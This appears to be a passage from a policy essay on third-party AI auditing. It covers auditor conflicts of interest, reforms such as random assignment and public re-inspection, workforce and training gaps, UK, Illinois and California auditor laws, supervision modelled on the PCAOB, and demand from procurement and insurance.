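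A third round of reports came out in late 2026. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, call the documents legalistic, long and often hard to understand, and have built a tool that lets an AI assistant search them. Because the reports are public, outsiders can compare auditors, which the Gujarat researchers could do only by sending in engineers. On 4 December the Commission began a six-week consultation on how well the Act is working. It could use the review to end the silence on duties under investigation and reconsider who picks the auditor.

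### A dispute over software compliance reports

In 2026 an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a start-up that automates compliance work, of fabricating evidence for information-security certificates and SOC 2 reports, the kind of reports that software companies such as Ostrel buy. The whistleblower also said Delve sent customers to audit firms that approved the reports without proper checks. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) presents these claims as allegations. According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, Delve disputes them and says its reports resemble one another because they use standard industry templates.

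Neither account establishes who is right. Fabricated reports and honest reports based on a template could look much the same, so a customer can't settle the question by reading them. Someone would have to visit a few of the companies and repeat the tests.

Any software supplier that brings clients to an auditor creates an additional conflict of interest. If one supplier sends an auditor 100 companies that each pay $10,000 a year, the auditor depends on that supplier for $1 million a year. The auditor could afford to lose any one of the companies over a harsh report, but it would be much more reluctant to upset the supplier.

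### Weighing the remedies

Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms that stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also call for urgent work on payment methods that make auditors less dependent on their clients. The evidence suggests that assigning auditors is the most promising starting point for compulsory audits, because it stops a company from replacing a critical auditor with a gentler one.

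A regulator could draw Halvern's auditor at random from those qualified for the job, excluding any with recent ties to the company. Without the qualification requirement, the draw might send a team of accountants to judge Halvern's biology tests. A single three-year term would give the auditor time to learn how the company works. If Halvern couldn't renew the appointment, the auditor would have no future audit fees from it to protect. The EU has taken a small step in this direction by letting its AI Office arrange the outside assessment of a few AI systems. But a draw would offer little choice if only two or three organisations qualified.

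An assigned auditor can also still be swayed by a bribe or the hope of a consulting contract. An auditor who faces a 20% chance of losing $10 million might still lie for more than $2 million. Banning auditors from other paid work for the company, during their term and for some years afterwards, would make such a payment harder to disguise.

Paying assigned auditors from a pool also helps. If Halvern negotiated the fee with its assigned auditor, it could push for a price too low to pay for proper tests, as plants did in Gujarat. A flat fee from a pool prevents this but can reward auditors for doing less work. If a thorough audit costs $800,000 and the pool pays $1 million, an auditor who does only $200,000 of work profits by $800,000 instead of $200,000. Someone therefore needs to check the quality of the audits.

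Much less evidence supports rotating auditors. Gujarat already limited auditors to three consecutive years with a plant, and the auditors still falsified more than a quarter of their readings. A lenient auditor who has to leave one client can use a reputation for leniency to attract another. If the company picks the replacement, compulsory rotation also gives it a respectable excuse to drop a critical auditor. Rotation works better when a regulator picks the successor, who then has no reason to hide the previous auditor's mistakes.

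Greater liability discourages auditors from lying, but it can also make them say less, because an auditor who says nothing can't be sued for a false statement. Albert suspects that the accounting firms gave no opinion on duties under investigation partly because they feared legal trouble. A law that increased liability should therefore also require auditors to give a conclusion on every duty, or a specific reason when they can't reach one. The FRONTIER Act would instead give licensed verifiers immunity.

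Public re-inspection is probably the easiest reform to introduce, since it doesn't change who picks or pays the auditor. Illinois could send inspectors to recheck a fifth of the factual claims in each audit, starting with timesheets, logs and lists of exemptions. The inspectors would need access to unredacted material, which the current law doesn't give them. They would also need supervision. In New York City, nobody knew how much the inspectors were missing until the comptroller repeated their work.

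These reforms work well together. If re-inspection raised the chance of detection to 20% and limits on dismissal cut *q* from 40% to 10%, the loss needed to make honesty more profitable than dishonesty would fall from $40 million to $2.5 million. Even a small research group might have that much to lose.

None of them helps when an auditor can please the client without lying. In Desai's example, an evaluator agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, which customers mistake for a broader endorsement. Every sentence in such a report may be true, so an inspector who rechecked it would find nothing wrong. The EU's platform audits have the same weakness when they use the company's definition of "timely", as does an Illinois audit of a framework that promises only "appropriate expert testing". Someone other than the company has to decide what the audit covers and what counts as a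 pass.

Letting companies choose their auditors is still defensible when certification is voluntary. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, even in Gujarat. Ostrel may gain more from a strict auditor than a lenient one if it wants to convince a sceptical retailer or insurer that can tell the two apart. Halvern has less reason to pay for a strict auditor in Illinois, where a clean report from any competent auditor satisfies the law.

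## What people, institutions and money does an assurance market need?

Choosing auditors at random works only if there are enough good ones to choose from. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, estimates that 524 firms sold AI assurance in the UK and employed 12,572 people. Their gross value added, which is roughly their revenue minus what they bought from other firms, was about £1.01 billion.

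Most of those firms couldn't act as third-party auditors of a company such as Halvern. The total includes 225 AI developers, 182 diversified firms and 33 companies that adopted AI for their own use. Only 84 were specialists, mostly small, and they contributed £0.36 billion. Many suppliers sell advice, training or software tools, which can help a client prepare for an audit but aren't audits.

The count is also uncertain. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) repeats the figure of 524 but also says the 2024 analysis identified 161 UK-based assurance firms. The difference may be foreign firms that sell in Britain. In 2026 the trade association techUK and BCS, the professional body for British computing, were still quoting the 2024 figure for value added.

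Forecasts for the British assurance market in 2035 range from £6.53 billion, if recent growth continues, to £18.8 billion, if barriers to AI adoption fall. These imply annual growth of about 18% and 30%. Neither forecast measures the quality of the work, so sales of worthless certificates would count towards both.

### How many people frontier audits would take

Suppose there are ten frontier developers, and auditing each one takes 15 people four months a year. The work comes to:

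10 × 15 × 4/12 = 50 person-years

The estimate is rough, but METR's team at Anthropic suggests that it isn't too high. METR's six embedded employees would supply six person-years of work a year if they were full-time, compared with five for each audit in the example.

Fifty person-years of audits may take many more than 50 people, because auditors also have to train, develop tests and find clients. If audits took up 60% of their time, the field would need 83 auditors. If all ten developers wanted their audits in the same four months, it would need 150 auditors working on them at once.

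That is a small fraction of the British assurance workforce but a large share of the people who can evaluate a frontier model. METR and Apollo Research each had at most a few dozen staff in 2025. UK AISI had more than 100 technical staff, but they worked for the government and had their own research to do. The specialist evaluators could probably staff a few thorough audits a year between them, and anyone assigned to an audit would stop developing the tests needed for the next one.

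Certifying ordinary products takes more people, but the skills they need are more common. If 5,000 companies like Ostrel each needed 15 days of an auditor's time a year, the work would take about 340 people. Britain might find them among its information-security auditors, given some training. A national headcount doesn't show this difference in skills, because it counts someone who could spot a flawed biology test the same as someone who checks whether a policy is signed.

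### Testers who can't audit and auditors who can't test

Assessors need both an auditor's discipline and enough knowledge of machine learning to question a test. A researcher without that discipline might find a way to get dangerous advice from Halvern's model, but keep no record that would let a second team repeat the test. An accountant would carefully document that Halvern's biologists worked 200 hours, but might not notice that they had tested the model with its search tool switched off.

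Accounting firms and evaluation labs each lack part of what an AI audit requires, according to Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* They expect the large accounting firms to hire technical staff easily but to struggle to fit that expertise into a method that meets auditing standards. The evaluation labs have the expertise, but they test models and don't usually attest to compliance.

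Accountants already work with experts from other fields. When a company owes large pensions, its auditor may rely on an actuary to estimate the cost, but the auditor still has to judge whether the actuary is competent and whether the work supports the audit opinion. A similar team could audit Halvern, but the person signing the report would need to know enough to challenge the biologists, because otherwise the signature would only make their opinion look more official.

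For the British roadmap, the Alan Turing Institute studied what AI auditors need to know. All auditors need to understand risks, regulation, ethics and the sector they work in. Those who audit governance also need skills such as leadership, while technical assessors need deeper knowledge of complex AI systems. Firms mostly train auditors themselves, because outside courses are expensive and often of little practical use. DSIT concludes that aspiring auditors have no clear route into the field. This affects small firms most, because they can't easily spare an experienced auditor to teach a beginner.

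Groves and colleagues recommend certifying professionals in separate "tracks", so that someone could qualify to assess medical chatbots without also qualifying to audit a bank. Their interviewees generally supported certification but disagreed about who should offer it, and some warned that certification might not make practice consistent enough to improve it. They also disagreed about technical standards. Some wanted standards to clarify the scope of the work, while others had found that standards limited what an assessor could examine.

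The disagreement comes from only 15 interviews, but it is a good reason not to make one examination compulsory yet. An examination written today would tie the definition of competence to today's methods. Tracks with short renewal periods would reduce that risk, especially for technical testers.

Groves and colleagues also recommend that training and standards show how assurance serves a client's business priorities as well as accountability. That may help auditors find work where no law requires an audit. But an auditor trained to think about the client's sales may find it harder to write a report that would hurt them, so the strong professional norms that the study also recommends would have to address this conflict clearly.

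### What Britain has delivered since its roadmap

The British government considered certifying individual professionals, certifying the methods that assurance firms use, and accrediting the firms themselves. It chose to start with the professionals. Standards for AI are still developing, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) worried that certifying a method now could suggest that experts agree when they don't, and make the method harder to update.

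Cost was another concern. The roadmap cites a 2021 survey on the Common Criteria, the older security scheme, which found that certification took six months to a year on average and that many firms opted out because of the price. If an AI assurance firm waited a year for approval of its test method, the method might no longer be useful by then.

The government had reason to worry about quality. None of the existing certifications for AI assurance skills came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body, and UKAS was still piloting accreditation for certifiers under ISO/IEC 42001. The roadmap cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.

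Progress since then has been slow. The roadmap appeared in September 2025, and in June 2026 the government announced the consortium that is supposed to build the profession. BCS, which leads the consortium, says its first-year tasks include a skills framework, a voluntary code of ethics with a registration process, and a statement of what information auditors need. If the year began in June, these should arrive by mid-2027. At the pace of early 2026, the average large developer would release about 11 flagship models between September 2025 and mid-2027.

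A code of ethics doesn't have to change with every model, so the delay matters less than that comparison suggests. It matters more for the skills framework, because colleges and employers can't plan courses around it until it exists. The consortium's founding members include UKAS, the certifier BSI and the Ada Lovelace Institute, but no company or non-profit that specialises in testing frontier models. Such organisations may still contribute through the observers or the industry advisory group.

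The roadmap also promised an £11 million innovation fund, with a first round of applications in spring 2026. OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) describes it as support for research, pilot projects and prototypes. In January 2026, NPL, Britain's national measurement laboratory, announced that it would lead a new Centre for AI Measurement to meet the fund's objectives. The government awarded NPL's contract directly, and it is worth £10.5 million before tax over an estimated four years from April 2026, according to the government's procurement site, Find a Tender (2026).

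If that money comes out of the fund, only about £500,000 remains for everyone else. The centre could still benefit small firms, since its tasks include helping industry develop and validate assurance products. Better measurement would also be valuable because results from different evaluators diverge so widely. But £10.5 million over four years is about £2.6 million a year, enough for perhaps 15 or 20 specialists. The September programme for techUK's *One year on* (2026) still included a discussion of what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications".

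### Auditors without a profession

Illinois has ordered audits from 2028, but Malackowski and Malackowski write that its law "describes a profession that does not exist". The law requires auditors to be competent but does not set up a licence, a register or a board that could discipline bad ones. Malackowski and Malackowski run AIQA Global, an AI assurance company, and would benefit from a new profession, but their description of the law is fair. The law bans shared financial interests but might allow unpaid research partnerships, so they go too far when they say it forbids the research relationships that many evaluators have with developers.

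NetChoice, a trade association that opposed the law, complained in its *Veto Request Letter to Gov. Pritzker on Illinois SB 315* that the necessary auditing standards and certifying bodies "simply do not exist", and that companies would be penalized for failing to do the impossible. Its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) called the timeline unrealistic.

The lack of a certifying body doesn't make compliance impossible, because the law doesn't require one. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the law, which suggests that they expect to find auditors. NetChoice's point about standards is stronger, because two auditors could examine Halvern using quite different methods and both say they had followed generally accepted practice. This would probably produce audits that nobody can compare, which is a weakness, though companies could still comply.

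Malackowski and Malackowski believe that professions always form in the same order, with measurement first and a trusted market last. They point to Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical goods in Chicago in 1894, and to the American securities laws of 1933 and 1934. The second example also supports NetChoice's argument, because New York had been licensing public accountants since 1896, so Congress could draw on an existing profession when it made audits compulsory. Illinois has allowed about a year and a half between signing its law and requiring audits.

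In September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). One of them, SB 813, sets up a voluntary framework for independent verification organisations from January 2027 (Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). A state agency will convene working groups on safety standards and set requirements for the organisations' expertise, methods and independence.

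The other law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, nobody may sell a "covered" audit without registering. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), a covered audit is an assessment of internal controls, processes or systems needed for compliance with state law. A voluntary AIUC-1 audit of Ostrel's agent might therefore fall outside the register.

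Members of the public can report misconduct by a registered auditor, and the agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) also shows how legislators softened the bill. An early version would have made auditors wait 12 months after an audit before joining the client's staff, and would have opened the register in 2027. The final law bans auditors from seeking or accepting a job with the client only during the audit, so an auditor could apply for a job at Halvern as soon as its audit ends.

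Registration also doesn't show that an auditor is competent. Auditors must supply information about themselves and pay a fee, but the law's official summary mentions no examination. Licensed accountants are exempt from some of the rules under certain conditions, and the state accountancy board would investigate complaints against them. The board has experience disciplining people, but it may not be able to judge whether a safety test was any good.

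California will register auditors but won't require frontier developers to hire them. Illinois does require audits, though it doesn't register the auditors. The software industry's main objection to California's laws is that they add one state's auditing system while national and international standards are still developing. Virginia may soon add another, since its legislature has told a commission to recommend how to license auditors and the Transparency Coalition expects a bill in early 2027. If several states shared a register, small evaluators would not have to pay and report to each state separately.

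### What happened when Europe tightened its rules on medical devices

After the scandal over PIP's breast implants, the EU passed a stricter medical-device regulation in 2017 that raised the standards for products and their assessors at the same time. It demanded more clinical evidence, required notified bodies to assess more products and made every notified body apply for a new designation.

More than 50 notified bodies had worked under the old law, but only about 20 had been designated under the new one when it took effect in May 2021, a year later than planned. By October 2022, manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications and the notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates, according to the European Commission. Even at 120 certificates a month, clearing the backlog would have taken more than four years.

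Meanwhile, about 22,800 certificates issued under the old law were due to expire, some 17,000 of them in the first five months of 2024. Hospitals could have lost access to safe devices. In March 2023 the EU extended the transition to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for others, if manufacturers met certain conditions. By 2025 there were about 50 notified bodies again.

Many manufacturers also contributed to the queue by applying late or sending incomplete files, partly because they expected more time. Each extension makes that expectation more reasonable, and companies that prepared early get little benefit from having done so.

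Extending old certificates was tolerable for hip implants because an implant certified in 2019 is usually the same product in 2024. It would work badly for a chatbot whose supplier changes the model every few months. If AI assessors are scarce, assessing the most dangerous systems first would be better than extending all the old certificates.

The Illinois audits are unlikely to produce a queue like this, since they will apply to only a few companies. The danger is greater for Europe's high-risk AI systems, which the same notified bodies will have to assess on top of their medical work. Legislators there have already postponed the rules once, partly because assessors weren't ready.

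### Who would supervise the auditors

The American accounting profession largely supervised itself until Enron collapsed. In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the model for the "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues want. The board registers audit firms, inspects a sample of their work, and can fine them or bar them from auditing public companies. It inspects the largest firms every year and the others at least once every three years. Most of its money comes from a levy on the audited companies, so an auditor can't cut the board's budget by complaining.

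There is some evidence that inspection makes auditors more candid. The accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors that the board could inspect with others whose governments kept its inspectors out. Those that could be inspected were more likely to report serious weaknesses in a client's controls and to warn that a client might go out of business. The threat of inspection seems to have had this effect even before an inspector arrived.

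Supervision hasn't made bad audits rare, though. In 2023 the PCAOB's inspectors found that auditors had gathered too little evidence to support their opinions in 46% of the audits they reviewed. The board picks riskier audits to review, and a poorly supported opinion may still be correct. But these failures came two decades after Enron, in a field with settled standards and a great many trained people.

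A supervisor for frontier audits could be small. If its inspectors spent one day rechecking for every five days of auditing, ten audits a year would need about ten inspectors. Recruiting them may be harder than paying them, because they would need the same rare skills as the auditors. The supervisor could borrow technical staff from a government institute, as long as they hadn't worked on the audits they were checking.

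California's register is much weaker than the PCAOB if it relies on complaints. Customers see only the finished report, and a company that hired a lenient auditor has no reason to complain. Employees of the audit firm may know what went wrong, so the law's whistleblower protection is one of its more useful parts. Routine inspections would help more, and the state could pay for them from registration fees, though high fees might drive out small evaluators.

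A supervisor would also need incident data to check whether systems with clean audits do less harm. Serious incidents at frontier developers alone may be too rare for this. If ten developers each had one every five years, five audit firms of equal size would average two incidents each among their clients over that period, too few to tell a bad auditor from an unlucky one. Reports of near misses would provide more evidence. American aviation has collected these since 1976 through a confidential system run by NASA, which is not the agency that punishes pilots.

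### Private, public or mixed

Private auditors can pay staff more than a government can, expand faster when demand rises, and specialise. A national institute doesn't need to check a small company's AI refund agent, and taxpayers have little reason to fund that check. But private auditors tend to choose work that pays well, and some important checks have no paying client.

Government testers can fill that gap. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in September 2025. DeepSeek had no reason to buy that evaluation from an American auditor. Governments can also use classified knowledge about weapons, which a private firm would rarely be allowed to see. UK AISI has this advantage too, but DSIT notes that AISI concentrates on the security risks of advanced AI and doesn't cover assurance along the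 whole supply chain. AISI therefore won't check, for example, whether hospital chatbots give wrong doses.

A public body doesn't have to please clients, but it does answer to ministers. The British roadmap is a plan for economic growth as much as for safety, and it presents assurance as a way to encourage firms to adopt AI. A department that promises an £18.8 billion industry may not welcome reports that slow AI adoption. If an institute depends on voluntary access, a developer can also respond to a critical report by refusing to hand over its next model.

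A mixed system looks best for frontier developers. Private teams would do most of the assurance work, a public supervisor would choose the teams and recheck a sample of their work, and government institutes would test for dangers that involve state secrets. The supervisor should probably be separate from the department that promotes AI. Singapore has tried a lighter form of cooperation in a pilot that paired assurance providers with companies using generative AI. Such pairing gives auditors practice on real products.

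Money shouldn't be the obstacle. If a person-year costs $400,000 including computing and overheads, the ten audits would cost $20 million a year, or $2 million each. Halvern would pay 0.2% of its $1 billion revenue. Ten inspectors would bring the total to $24 million, all of which developers could cover through a levy.

### Where demand comes from

Outside the frontier companies, most assurance is voluntary, so someone has to be willing to pay for it. techUK says demand is accelerating because investors ask for evidence, insurers consider assurance when deciding on cover, and purchasing teams put AI governance into contracts. It gives no figures, and many of its members would gain from a bigger market.

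Procurement is probably the quickest way to create demand for assurance, since a large buyer can change its contracts without waiting for a new law. StateScoop reports that California has recently started requiring AI suppliers that want state contracts to address bias, civil rights violations and harmful content. The effect on assurance depends on what the state accepts as proof. Suppliers won't need an auditor if they can simply declare that they comply, but every serious bidder will have to pay for independent testing if the state requires recent results from an outside body.

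Liability works more slowly. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible after its chatbot misinformed a passenger about a discount for bereaved travellers, but the damages were only about C$650. A company won't pay for a $30,000 audit to avoid a few claims of that size. From 9 December 2026 EU countries have to apply new product liability rules that explicitly cover software, including AI. These let injured people claim compensation without proving negligence, so makers of medical chatbots will have more to lose.

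Lawsuits can also make companies afraid of good audits. Suppose an auditor tells Ostrel in March that its agent leaks customers' addresses, and Ostrel fixes the fault in June. Customers harmed in May could use the report to show that Ostrel knew about the fault. Ostrel's lawyers may therefore prefer a narrow audit that is unlikely to find anything. Courts or legislators could reduce this problem by giving credit to companies that search thoroughly for faults and fix them quickly.

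Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Insurers have little data on AI losses, and one faulty model could cause claims from thousands of customers on the same day. Some insurers still sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025, Armilla, a Canadian start-up, and insurers at Lloyd's of London launched a policy that can pay out when an AI tool performs much worse than it did in an initial assessment.

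Exclusions increase demand for audits only if passing an audit can restore the cover. If Ostrel's insurer excludes every loss from generative AI, a certificate makes no difference to the policy unless the insurer offers to remove the exclusion after a successful test. Armilla's approach also gives the insurer a direct reason to measure performance accurately, because an inflated starting score would make a later drop, and therefore a claim, more likely.

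An insurer can offer only a limited discount, however. Suppose it expects to pay Ostrel $10,000 a year in claims, and a rigorous audit would cut that to $6,000. The insurer can take at most $4,000 off the annual premium without losing money, which doesn't cover a $30,000 audit. Discounts could cover the cost of thorough audits for systems that might cause very large losses, but most small companies will buy assurance mainly to win customers.

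### Whether rigour pays

Customers reward rigorous assurance only if they can recognise it. DSIT commissioned a survey of 1,347 British business leaders and found that 98% were familiar with risk assessments and 94% with compliance audits, but only 35% with red-teaming, the one method of the three in which somebody attacks the system. DSIT also found that most buyers of assurance wanted to protect their reputation, and that members of the public looked for familiar brands, recommendations and quality marks.

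A buyer who wants protection from blame may be satisfied with a cheap badge. Suppose Ostrel can get one for $5,000 or a rigorous audit for $30,000, and the retailer asks only whether the agent is certified. Either would win the contract, so Ostrel saves $25,000 by choosing the badge. If a competitor buys the badge, Ostrel can't afford to keep paying for rigorous audits for long.

In the 2000s, the economist Benjamin Edelman found that websites with a privacy seal from TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. Dubious companies had the most to gain from looking respectable, and the seal was easy enough to get. The Better Business Bureau's seal didn't have this problem because it was stricter, but companies still bought TRUSTe's.

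Evidence from insurance is a little more encouraging. After heavy losses from ransomware around 2020, many cyber insurers began refusing to cover companies that didn't use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. They required a specific control that they could check rather than a general certificate. British officials also cite 92% fewer insurance claims among organisations with the controls in Cyber Essentials, a government-backed security scheme. As with HITRUST's breach figures, some of the difference is probably because careful organisations are more likely to join.

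No comparable claims record yet shows that any AI certificate reduces losses. Insurers could start to build one by recording which certificate each customer holds, which version of the system it covers and what goes wrong. They would have to share the results, because a single insurer may see too few claims to learn much. Until then, insurers that offer a discount for certified systems are relying largely on the certifier's reputation.

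Audits also favour large companies, because much of the cost is fixed. A $30,000 audit costs a company with $1 million in sales 3% of its revenue, but costs one with $100 million only 0.03%. The small company may then drop a promising product, or choose a cheap certification because it is the only one it can afford. The EU's AI Act requires notified bodies to consider small companies' needs when setting fees, but this helps only the few small companies that need a notified body.

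Sharing evidence would save more. If a thousand companies build products on Halvern's model, they shouldn't each have to investigate how Halvern trained it. One $2 million audit of Halvern, with results that its customers' auditors could use, would cost $2,000 per customer. Ostrel's auditor could then spend the whole budget on the refund agent itself. This only works if the Halvern audit covers the version of the model that Ostrel rents and Halvern lets Ostrel's auditor read more than the summary.
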